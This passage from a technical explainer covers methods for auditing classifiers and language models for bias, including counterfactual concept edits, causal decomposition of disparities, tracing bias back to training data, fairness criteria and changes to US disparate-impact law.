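1. The model decided on a sample of unedited inputs. If it cited a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the audit dropped that concept.
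2. For each remaining concept, a language model wrote two versions of about 200 inputs, one that emphasised the concept and one that removed or reversed it. The model under audit decided on both.
3. If the model cited the concept in more than 30% of its responses to the pairs whose decisions flipped, the audit dropped it. Otherwise McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, determined whether the effect was significant.
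4. The audit added more inputs and repeated the test, usually for four to six stages in total. It dropped concepts that had less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance.

Testing the same concept repeatedly makes it more likely that a low p-value will occur by chance. With five equally spaced tests at a threshold of 0.05, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, which are very strict at first and relax as the data accumulate. If the final threshold is 0.00125, the threshold halfway through is about 0.000005. A test can still stop early if the effect is very strong. Together, the stopping rules saved about a third of the cost of testing every concept on every input.

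The audit reported 52 effects. The table groups them by task and gives the range of net flip rates in percentage points.

| Task | Change that raised acceptance | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Signals of female gender | 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 |
| Hiring | Black-sounding names or similar signals | 2.7 to 5.1 | 5 |
| Hiring | Better Spanish | 4.0 | 1 |
| Loans | Signals of female gender | 1.5 to 2.8 | 5 |
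| Loans | Minority race or ethnicity | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 1 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 2.1 to 4.8 | 3 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
| Admissions | Signals of female gender | 2.6 to 6.0 | 3 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 2.6 to 5.8 | 4 |

One loan decision by Claude Sonnet 4 shows how a model's stated reasons can hide such an influence. The applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him on the grounds that the income was implausible for a janitor and suggested fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, this change of ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points, but the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of its responses to flipped pairs.

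Every gender effect in the audit favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected the models, but they have no direct evidence for this. They also tested only one job, so the hiring results don't show whether the models would favour women who apply to be nurses. Several of the 52 effects come from different signals of the same attribute, so there are fewer than 52 separate biases. For example, GPT-4.1's preference for women in hiring accounts for three of the effects.

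A concept missing from the table may still have had an effect. Of the 90 concepts tested on Claude Sonnet 4 in the hiring task, the audit reported 6, found 19 not significant, and dropped the other 65 because the model cited them. Some of the dropped effects were far larger than the reported ones. Living in the employer's city rather than a distant country raised acceptance by 20 points, and proficient English raised it by 21.5. An auditor who wants to know everything that influences a classifier should keep such concepts, because a factor can be unfair even if the model cites it.

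The filter can also make a model look unbiased if the model often mentions the concept being tested. In admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race concept in 67.5% of its responses to unedited applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. The audit therefore dropped the concept for Grok but reported an effect of 2.6 points for GPT-4.1. It reported no biases for Grok in this task. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter sometimes counts a mention as a reason for the decision, such as when Grok noted an applicant's background but called it irrelevant to the loan.

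### How solid the reported effects are

Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, although all 52 reportedly passed a much stricter test. The results differ because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which is meant for two independent samples. It ignores the pairing, so the intervals are too wide, as in the loan example.

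The Spanish effect shows how much too wide the published intervals are. Its interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, but its p-value of 0.0000006 implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, and therefore an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.6 points. All 52 reported effects passed a paired test with a threshold of 0.0016 or lower, so intervals that used the pairing should all exclude zero. The 67% is therefore a poor reason to doubt that the effects are real.

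The exact sizes of the effects are more doubtful, because strict thresholds tend to exaggerate the effects that pass. A true effect close to the limit of what the test can detect will mostly pass when chance has made it look larger. With 1,600 pairs, a 20% flip rate and a threshold of 0.001, that limit is 4.6 points, while the median reported effect was 3.1. Many of the effects may therefore be somewhat smaller than reported. Arcuschin and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because the strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, but this is true only of the number of biases. An auditor who needs an accurate size should measure the effect again on new inputs.

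The wording of the edits adds uncertainty. Arcuschin and colleagues generated the edits for nine hiring concepts three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. The direction of each effect stayed the same, but its size varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.64 points. For one gender concept, the three estimates were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. A confidence interval from a single set of edits doesn't include this variation.

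A follow-up on the Spanish effect shows how easy it is to read too much into small samples. Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models to see whether they value languages in general or respond to a perceived ethnic background. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points. Mandarin raised acceptance by 5.5 points in one model but by no more than 2.5 in the others. The researchers conclude that an ethnic or cultural component best fits the pattern.

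Four of these 16 tests had p-values below 0.05, but none would pass the corrected threshold for 16 tests, which is about 0.003. The lowest p-value was 0.013. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, the only model for which the main audit had reported the Spanish effect. The conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis to test further, but these results don't establish it.

### Concepts that act together

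Testing concepts one at a time can miss a bias. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier labels a mole malignant whenever the photograph shows a ruler or an ink mark, and one photograph shows both. Removing only one of them doesn't change the label, because the other is still there. An auditor who tried each edit separately would wrongly conclude that neither concept affected this decision.

*Minimal concept sets* solve this problem. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for two kinds:

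- A *contrastive* set changes the prediction if one removes all the concepts in it. No smaller part of the set is enough. In the mole photograph, this is {ruler, ink}.
- An *abductive* set preserves the prediction if one keeps its concepts and removes all others. Again, no smaller part is enough. The mole photograph has two such sets, {ruler} and {ink}.

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to test. Canizales and colleagues make the search manageable by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the classifier away from its original prediction, so that a single run of the classifier is enough to test each set. They also limit one of their searches to sets of at most two concepts, which leaves about 45,000 candidates. The assumption fails for some classifiers, such as one that outputs 1 whenever an odd number of concepts are present.

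The method was tested on five image classifiers to find sets of concepts that explain a whole group of images, such as all the cats that a classifier recognised. Many groups yielded hundreds or thousands of sets, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover every image in a group. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets did, so an auditor who can't search beyond pairs may still find the most common patterns.

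Some of the sets showed that the classifier relied on context. For some photographs of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" was enough for it to recognise a ship. Other sets were harder to interpret, such as one for ships that included "sausage", which could be a quirk of the classifier or an error in locating the concept inside it. The method removes concepts from a network's internal activity, so an auditor of a black box would have to edit the inputs instead.

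Pairs of concepts can also work in the opposite way, with neither having an effect unless the other is present. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) measures such joint effects in diagnoses by language models, because some medical findings are informative only in combination. For two concepts a and b, the joint effect is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

where v is the output when only the listed concepts are present. If the classifier outputs 1 only when both are present, the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the ruler and the ink, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive value means that the concepts reinforce each other, and a negative value that they partly duplicate each other. A difference between subgroups is also a joint effect. For example, the effect of gray hair on the age classifier depends on whether the person is a man or a woman.

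Averages over many inputs don't always reveal that a feature duplicates information elsewhere in the input. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes a measure that sorts inputs by what is enough for a correct prediction: only the feature, only the rest of the input, either one alone, or only the two together. The feature's importance is the share of inputs where the prediction fails without it. Inputs where either one is enough, such as a photograph that shows both the ruler and ink, don't count toward the feature's importance.

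Joint effects matter for discrimination because a protected attribute may have a large effect only in combination with another concept. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, describe an income classifier in which the effect of age depends on marital status. Their method uses a causal graph to find the feature that the protected attribute affects most, then varies the two together. It improved the search for discriminatory decisions in 1,209 of 1,296 experimental settings. But Du and Chen count a pair of inputs as discriminatory even if the inputs differ in both features, so some of the additional cases may be due to marital status alone. An auditor can check this by also varying each feature separately.

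Testing every combination is rarely practical. Forty concepts form 780 pairs, and testing them along with the individual concepts lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00006. The auditor would need more inputs to detect the same effect and an edit for each combination. It makes more sense to choose a few pairs in advance, such as a protected attribute and a concept that depends on it in the causal graph, or two concepts that could both indicate the same thing.

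## Tracing a measured effect to the source of the bias

After showing that an effect is real, an auditor needs to find its source, because the repair depends on the source. A hiring classifier that accepts fewer women than men may be reacting to the applicant's sex or to something else that differs between women and men, or it may have learned from unfair decisions in its training data. Deleting the sex field would remove only the reaction to sex itself.

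### Splitting a disparity into parts

Suppose a hiring classifier calculates an applicant's probability of acceptance as

acceptance = 0.60 − 0.20 × career gap − 0.02 × woman,

where "career gap" and "woman" are 1 if they apply to the applicant and 0 if they don't. In this invented example, 50% of women and 10% of men have a career gap. The average is then 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58 for men and 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 for women.

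If sex and career gaps are linked only because sex influences gaps, the total effect of being a woman is −0.10. The direct effect is −0.02. The other −0.08 is the *indirect effect*, with the career gap as a mediator, because women are 40 percentage points more likely to have a gap and a gap has an effect of −0.20.

Deleting the sex field therefore removes only a fifth of the effect. Retraining the classifier without that field may remove even less. If equal numbers of women and men apply, five out of six applicants with a career gap are women. A new classifier trained on the old one's decisions would use the gap as a proxy for sex and raise the penalty for a gap to about 0.21, leaving a disparity of about 0.084.

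To measure the total effect by editing men's applications, the auditor has to change the signs of sex and add career gaps until 50% of the applications have one.

Groups can also differ in ways that sex doesn't cause. Suppose the company advertises at women's colleges, so 40% of its female applicants are recent graduates, compared with 20% of its male applicants. If the classifier subtracts 0.05 for recent graduates, this difference adds −0.05 × 0.20 = −0.01 to the disparity. That contribution is a *spurious effect*, because changing an applicant's sex would not change when they graduated.

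Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give a formula that separates the three parts. In the hiring example, let f be the classifier's output and G the career gap an applicant would have as a man or as a woman:

- direct: E[f(woman, G as a man) | men] − E[f(man, G as a man) | men]
- indirect: E[f(woman, G as a woman) | men] − E[f(woman, G as a man) | men]
- spurious: E[f(woman, G as a woman) | women] − E[f(woman, G as a woman) | men]

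The word after the vertical bar shows whose applications the average covers. Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the women's average minus the men's. The table shows the same steps with numbers.

| Applications | Average acceptance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Men's, unedited | 0.57 | |
| Men's, with only sex changed | 0.55 | −0.02 (direct) |
| Men's, with sex changed and career gaps updated | 0.47 | −0.08 (indirect) |
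| Women's, unedited | 0.46 | −0.01 (spurious) |

To use the formula, the auditor only has to sort the concepts into three groups: the protected attribute, the mediators that depend on it, and the concepts that are associated with it but don't depend on it. Plečko and Bareinboim call this the *standard fairness model*. The auditor doesn't have to know how the mediators influence one another. But putting a concept in the wrong group assigns its share of the disparity to the wrong part.

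### What the disparity alone doesn't show

The same disparity can come from different mechanisms. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires people only if they are highly educated, in a society where education makes people less religious. The company hires all the non-believers and none of the believers, the largest possible disparity. But changing an applicant's religion would never change the decision, because the whole disparity is spurious. An auditor who measured only the effect of religion would find no effect, and a court that looked only at the hiring rates might wrongly conclude that the company rejects believers for their faith.

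A disparity near zero can also hide large effects. One of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations had a direct effect of about −0.81, but an indirect effect of about 0.80 in the other direction cancelled it, so the two groups' rates differed by less than 0.01.

The parts also help predict how much each repair would reduce the disparity. In another simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim started with a disparity of 0.352. Removing the spurious path would leave 0.121, and removing the indirect path would leave 0.306. Removing the direct path would leave 0.277, so a developer who started by deleting the protected attribute would leave most of the disparity in place.

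Plečko and Bareinboim use Berkeley admissions figures in which the admission rates of men and women differ by 14 percentage points. They show that a simple model with no direct effect of sex on admission can produce exactly this gap. In the model, men are 20 points more likely than women to apply to a science department, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 70 points, so the indirect effect is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14.

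The direct and indirect effects are harder to separate when one concept changes the effect of another. Suppose that a career gap lowers the classifier's output by 0.10 for men and 0.20 for women, and that sex has no other direct effect. The average output is 0.59 for men and 0.50 for women. If the auditor changes sex first, the direct effect is −0.01, because few men have a gap, and the indirect effect is −0.08. If the auditor changes the gaps first, the indirect effect is −0.04 and the direct effect is −0.05. Both pairs add up to −0.09. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two orders, which gives a direct effect of −0.03 and an indirect effect of −0.06. An auditor should also report the difference in penalties, since it shows that the classifier penalizes women more for the same gap. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call such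 a difference in reasoning between groups *procedural bias*, which they say can exist even when the groups' outcomes are equal.

### Why the direct effect depends on the vocabulary

As with age and gray hair, the size of the direct effect depends on which mediators the auditor lists. If the auditor of the hiring classifier doesn't list career gaps, the average gap rate of 0.10 + 0.40 × woman takes their place in the formula:

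acceptance = 0.60 − 0.20 × (0.10 + 0.40 × woman) − 0.02 × woman = 0.58 − 0.10 × woman.

The direct effect is now −0.10, although the classifier is the same. The auditor could also reduce the direct effect to zero by adding "women's sports club" to the vocabulary, if the remaining −0.02 came from the classifier penalizing women's sports clubs.

The total effect is −0.10 in every case, because it includes every consequence of changing the applicant's sex, whether or not the auditor has listed it.

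However, the measured total effect can depend on the vocabulary, because the framework of Bjøru and colleagues keeps everything outside the vocabulary fixed during an edit. An auditor who didn't list career gaps would change the applicant's name and pronouns, leave the career history alone, and measure −0.02, only a fifth of the total effect. Comparing the measured effect with the disparity in real decisions can expose the mistake. If the edits account for only 0.02 of a disparity of 0.10, either a mediator is missing or the rest of the disparity is spurious.

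### When a language model fills in the mediators

A classifier receives its inputs from the real world, so the career gaps in an audit are those of real applicants. A generative model, such as a language model, can also produce the mediators itself. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the decomposition to this case by replacing real-world mechanisms with the model's own in three stages:

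1. The model predicts the outcome for real people from their recorded characteristics.
2. The model receives only the protected attribute and concepts such as age, and produces both the mediators and the outcome.
3. The model produces everything, including who the people are.

For example, Plečko asked models to write a story about a 24-year-old White woman that mentions her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana every month. Another language model then extracted these facts from the story. Comparing the stages shows whether a bias comes from the model's beliefs about outcomes, mediators or populations. For an ordinary classifier, only the change at the first stage can be nonzero.

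Plečko tested ten open-weight models on US survey data about marijuana use, diabetes and income, with 8,192 people in each dataset. The analysis covered the effects that disadvantaged the protected group in the real data. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of these effects became stronger, 30% to 59% became weaker, and 7% to 44% changed direction.

In the real data on marijuana, the direct effect of belonging to a minority lowered monthly use by 3.8 percentage points. When Gemma 3 27B supplied the mediators and the outcome, the direct effect raised it by 4.3 points. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their biases than models from different developers, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a finding about one model applies to others from the same developer.

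These results matter when a language model writes the edits for a classifier audit. Suppose an auditor asks a language model to turn men's résumés into women's and to update whatever depends on sex. If the language model gives only 30% of the women a career gap, the measured total effect will be −0.02 − 0.20 × 0.20 = −0.06 instead of −0.10. It is safer to take the rate of career gaps from real applications and tell the language model which résumés should have one.

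### Patterns that point to a source

The size of each part narrows down the source of a bias but rarely proves it. The table lists the main sources, with the pattern each tends to produce and a further check. A classifier's bias can have several sources at once.

| Source | Typical pattern | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the protected attribute | Changing only the attribute changes decisions | Change several signals of the attribute separately and see whether the effect recurs |
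| Mediator or proxy | The attribute has little direct effect, but there is a large total effect or disparity | Change the mediator or proxy alone and see whether its effect accounts for the rest |
| Shortcut from skewed data | A concept that is irrelevant to the task has a direct effect | See whether the concept goes with the label in the training data, and whether accuracy drops where the two disagree |
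| Biased labels | There may be no suspicious effect, and predictions match the labels well in every group | Compare predictions with an independent measure of the true outcome |
| Too little data on a group | The classifier makes more mistakes in that group, often in both directions | Retrain with more examples from the group and see whether the mistakes decrease |
| Artefact of the explanation | The effect depends on the generator or wording, or appears after a meaningless edit | Repeat the test with a different editing method or with real pairs |

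An outside auditor can run the checks that only require querying the classifier, but needs the developer's help with those that require the training data or a retrained classifier.

Different sources of bias can produce the same measured effect. If changing only an applicant's sex lowers the score, the classifier uses sex, but it may have learned this from biased labels, because past recruiters rejected women who were as qualified as the men they hired. Or the recruiters may have judged everyone fairly, but the company kept the files of very few successful women. The developer can tell these apart by comparing the labels of women and men with the same qualifications. If the labels differ, collecting more of them from the same recruiters will not help.

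Similar checks could show why gray hair affected Bjøru and colleagues' age classifier more for men than for women. If the generator caused this difference, the difference should shrink in real photographs of the same people with natural and dyed hair. If the classifier saw too few gray-haired women in training, it should mistake old, gray-haired women in real photographs for young more often than comparable men. Retraining it with more photographs of such women should then reduce the difference.

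### Biases that leave no effect to find

A classifier can be badly biased even though changing the protected attribute has no effect on its decisions. Biased labels are one reason. In a well-known 2019 example, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It did not use race and scored patients by their predicted future health costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

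The direct effect of race on the score was zero because the algorithm didn't receive race as an input. The total effect can also look small in a case like this, because worse health raises a group's costs while poorer access to care lowers them. Testing the algorithm against its own labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those labels were the costs it was trained to predict. The bias appeared when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of illness. An auditor should therefore ask what the label records and whether the decision should depend on it.

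Measuring an effect can also fail to reveal unequal error rates. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease in everyone who has a certain blood marker. Sex doesn't affect who has the marker, but the marker is a better sign of the disease in men. The table shows invented results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Sick and diagnosed | Sick and missed | Healthy but diagnosed | Healthy and cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
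| Men | 90 | 10 | 110 | 790 |
| Women | 60 | 40 | 140 | 760 |

The classifier diagnoses 200 women and 200 men. Changing a patient's sex would never change the diagnosis, and the direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero. Yet the classifier misses 40% of the sick women and only 10% of the sick men.

This violates *equalized odds*, which Popoola and Sheppard define as requiring that people with the same true label have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group. Zhang and Bareinboim leave this criterion out of their analysis because it applies only when there is a true label. An auditor therefore has to compare error rates separately, using true labels. In this example, a classifier that took sex into account might make fewer mistakes about women, so the absence of an effect is part of the problem.

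Popoola and Sheppard point out that if a condition is more common in one group, a classifier generally can't achieve three goals at once: equal rates of positive predictions, equal error rates (equalized odds), and scores that mean the same thing in every group.

### Tracing bias to the training data

If the source seems to lie in the training data, the developer needs to know which records are responsible. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system for this called Gopher. It measures the *causal responsibility* of a set of records S as

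R(S) = (F_before − F_after) / F_before,

where F is a measure of bias, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates, before and after retraining the classifier without S. If removing some records reduces the difference from 0.20 to 0.08, their responsibility is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. A negative value means that removing the records makes the bias worse.

This is an intervention on the training data instead of on an input. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so Gopher searches in three steps:

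1. It describes sets of records by simple patterns, such as "female and at least 45 years old". It starts with single conditions and combines the promising ones.
2. It estimates how the classifier would change without each set. The estimate uses *influence functions*, which calculate approximately how a model's learned numbers depend on its training records, so Gopher doesn't have to retrain the model every time.
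3. It removes patterns that describe mostly the same records and reports the best of the rest.

On a German credit dataset, Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that favoured older people. Removing the women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the records, reduced the bias by 55.2%. Removing a group of older men with good credit histories, 6.25% of the records, reduced it by 35.8%, and removing a third group reduced it by 14.8%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the effect of removing one group depends on which other records remain. A developer therefore can't add them up to find the effect of removing several groups together.

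Results for other data were less striking. For a classifier of police stop-and-frisk records, the top pattern covered 16.9% of the data and accounted for 25.6% of the bias. For a neural network that predicted who earns more than $50,000, the top pattern covered 7.9% of the data and accounted for 12.0% of the bias. Influence functions greatly underestimated the effect of removing records from this network, so Gopher may have overlooked better patterns.

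The income data also show why a developer shouldn't rely only on the top of Gopher's list. The dataset records household income for married people and contains more married men than married women, which makes men look richer than they are. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, eliminated almost all of the bias. This pattern points most clearly to the error in the data, but Gopher ranked it low because the ranking favors small sets.

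Gopher can also look for changes to the records that would reduce the bias. In the credit data, relabelling the older women as men under 45 reduced it by 42.0%. This suggests that the classifier learned its preference partly from the link between age and good credit in these records. The relabelling helps diagnose the bias but would be a poor way to repair it, because the new records would be false.

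Pradhan and colleagues call any set of records a root cause if removing those records reduces the bias without reversing its direction. Such records may still be accurate. The older women in the credit data may have been good borrowers, and in that case removing their records could make the classifier less accurate. Someone has to inspect the records to find out whether they contain errors, reflect unfair treatment or describe a real difference.

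The method needs the training data, so an outside auditor usually can't use it. But its bias measure can be replaced, so an auditor could give the developer the measured effect of a concept and ask which training records produce it.

### Deciding whether an effect is unfair

Finding the source doesn't settle whether the effect is acceptable. The strictest common standard is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires that a person's prediction stay the same if their protected attribute had been different, along with everything that depends on it. For a person with characteristics x and attribute a, the condition is

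P(ŷ | do(A = a′), x, a) = P(ŷ | do(A = a), x, a) for every other value a′,

where the x and a after the comma describe the actual person.

The hiring classifier fails this test. A man without a career gap has a 0.60 probability of acceptance. If being a woman never removes a gap, 40 of every 90 such men would have had one as women, so their average probability as women would be 0.60 − 0.02 − 0.20 × 40/90 ≈ 0.49. If being a woman could also remove gaps, up to 50 of the 90 might have had one, and the average could be as low as about 0.47. The rates of career gaps among men and women are consistent with either figure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) therefore uses ranges of possible values instead of a single number.

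Plečko and Bareinboim object that counterfactual fairness can hold merely because two effects cancel out. In their example, women at a startup perform better than men, but an executive with an unconscious bias pays men more for the same performance. The two effects are equal in size, so every woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The salaries are counterfactually fair, although women earn less than their performance deserves. The criterion also ignores spurious effects, such as those of a neighbourhood that is associated with race but not caused by it.

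Another approach is to judge each path separately. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) explains that path-specific fairness requires the effect to be zero along a chosen set of forbidden paths and permits effects along the others. On the same data, the hiring classifier has an unfair effect of −0.02 if the employer forbids only the direct path, and −0.10 if the employer also forbids the path through career gaps.

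The main argument for permitting a mediator is that it is relevant to the decision. An employer has a legitimate interest in whether an applicant's skills are up to date, and a long break from work may affect them. Forbidding every mediator would require the employer to ignore some differences in qualifications and to compensate for inequalities that arose elsewhere.

The argument against permitting this path is that the mediator may be a product of unfair treatment. If women have more career gaps because families and employers expect them to look after children, penalising the gaps disadvantages women a second time for those expectations. An employer who wants to exclude women could also easily abuse the permission by choosing a requirement that few women meet and calling it relevant. If such differences are part of what sex is, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold, it would be even harder to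 treat the path through career gaps as separate from sex.

Evidence about job performance can narrow this disagreement. Suppose that employees with a career gap are 5 percentage points less likely to do well in the job. This would justify a penalty of at most 0.05, which would account for 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 of the indirect effect. The other 0.06 would come from an excessive penalty, which even someone who considers the mediator legitimate should reject. The employer would need a fair measure of job performance, because biased ratings by managers would make the penalty look more justified than it is.

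A single mediator can also combine acceptable and unacceptable influences. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that an indirect effect doesn't separate fair paths from unfair ones. A career gap might come from parental leave, illness or a year of travel, and an employer might have reason to treat these differently. If the applications give the reason for the gap, the auditor can split the concept and measure each part.

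Whether an effect is unfair sometimes depends on facts outside the data. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine an accounting firm where female applicants are younger on average because women tend to leave the profession earlier. Being younger puts them 14 points behind, which cancels the 14-point advantage they have over men of the same age. The age effect may be acceptable if women leave because they prefer other careers, but unfair if they leave because of how employers treat them, and the data would look the same in both cases.

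The auditor should therefore report the effect along each path and state which paths the employer has permitted and why. A single figure for "unfair bias" would hide the employer's choice of permitted paths.

### How the law draws the line

US anti-discrimination law has long made a similar distinction. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim connect it with the direct effect. *Disparate impact* means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. It can cover indirect and spurious effects. In the hiring example, the penalty of 0.02 for being a woman raises a question of disparate treatment, while the penalty for career gaps raises one of disparate impact. European law has similar categories, called direct and indirect discrimination.

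A disparate-impact claim about employment traditionally has three stages, as Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes:

1. The applicant shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

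A causal audit can show how much of the disparity comes from the career-gap penalty, whether the penalty matches a real difference in job performance, and how much the disparity would shrink if a skills test replaced the penalty.

In 2026, the US government withdrew much of its support for disparate-impact claims. Knappenberger reports that in June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. In its view, employers should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and applicants should have to prove that the practice caused the disparity. Under this reading, the penalty for career gaps would probably be lawful even if it were larger than job performance justifies.

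The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its own disparate-impact rules. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July and now requires discrimination to be intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

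These decisions change what federal agencies enforce, but they don't repeal the Civil Rights Act. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair who opposes the government's changes, argued in September that the act's disparate-impact provisions still cover AI hiring tools. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and its ruling could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. Until the Court rules, an employer who removes only the direct effect of sex may still face a claim over the career-gap penalty.

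## How well these explanations find biases that are known to be there

Auditors of a real classifier don't know its true biases, so an audit alone can't show whether its estimates are correct. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on classifiers where they can directly measure how a concept affects the predictions. They either plant a bias in the training data or collect pairs of inputs in which people have changed one concept by hand. The method has to estimate the same effects without seeing those exact edits.

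### Planting a bias

Goyal and colleagues planted a bias in their photographs of bathrooms and showers in four steps:

1. They pasted an object into a chosen share of the photographs of each room.
2. They trained a classifier to tell the two rooms apart.
3. They measured the true effect by comparing the classifier's output for each test photograph with and without the object.
4. They trained an image generator and estimated the effect from its images.

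The third step is necessary because skewed data don't always produce a biased classifier. When the two types of scene were easy to tell apart, the classifier ignored the object, so its true effect was zero. Goyal and colleagues therefore chose the two scenes that were easiest to confuse.

The table gives the effect of the object on the output for "bathroom". The experiment also included conditioning and TCAV, as did the earlier one with coloured bars.

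| Bathrooms with object | Showers with object | True effect | Two generated images compared | Original compared with generated | Conditioning | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Comparing two generated images gave estimates within about 0.06 of the true effect. Comparing an original image with a generated one underestimated each of the two largest effects by at least half. It also gave a higher estimate for a classifier with a true effect of 0.33 (estimated at 0.29) than for one with a true effect of 0.60 (estimated at 0.26), so an auditor who relied on it would have repaired the less biased classifier first.

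These figures come from the final version of the paper. In the first version, which used a different generator and different classifiers, both comparisons came close to the truth. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that worked with one generator will work with another.

The results on coloured handwritten digits were better. Both comparisons came within 0.005 of true effects between 0.06 and 0.09, while conditioning overestimated the effects by 64% to 111%. The exact effects were unknown for celebrity portraits, so Goyal and colleagues used estimates from a second generator, StarGAN, as a stand-in. For one classifier of men and women, the estimated effect of blond hair was 0.52 with StarGAN, and 0.59 and 0.51 with their own generator. This is weaker evidence than the other tests because both generators could make the same mistake.

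Most of the errors from conditioning and TCAV were false alarms, whereas the generator's worst errors were misses. But these tests probably overstate how well the generator works, because a pasted object is easy to separate from the scene.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To build the *CEBaB* benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews, because one can't paste bad service into a review the way one can paste an object into a photograph. Each editor received a review and a goal, such as making the food sound bad or removing any mention of the service, and had to leave everything else alone. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled each text's food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown, and five people gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched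 the editor's goal.

The edits show directly how a classifier responds to each concept. Changing the food from bad to good raised one classifier's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in the human ratings. Changing the service raised the prediction by 1.42 stars but the human ratings by only 0.98, so the classifier gave service too much weight.

To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compare its estimate with the effect of the human edit:

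error = average of d(f(x′) − f(x), estimate),

where x is a review, x′ is its edited version, and f gives five probabilities, one for each star rating. They use three distances d. The Euclidean distance measures the overall error, the cosine distance measures only the error in direction, and the third distance measures only the error in size.

Suppose an edit changes the five probabilities by (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5, −0.1). An estimate with half of each change has a direction error of 0, a size error of 0.33 and an overall error of 0.33. An estimate with the right numbers but all the signs reversed has a direction error of 2 (the worst possible), a size error of 0 and an overall error of 1.33.

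The table gives the errors for a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. Someone auditing a black box can use only the methods that don't need access to the network.

| Method | Needs access to the network | Overall error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the four concepts | no | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching with another review | no | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
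| Conditioning | no | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| INLP (erases the concept from the network's representation) | yes | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| TCAV | yes | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
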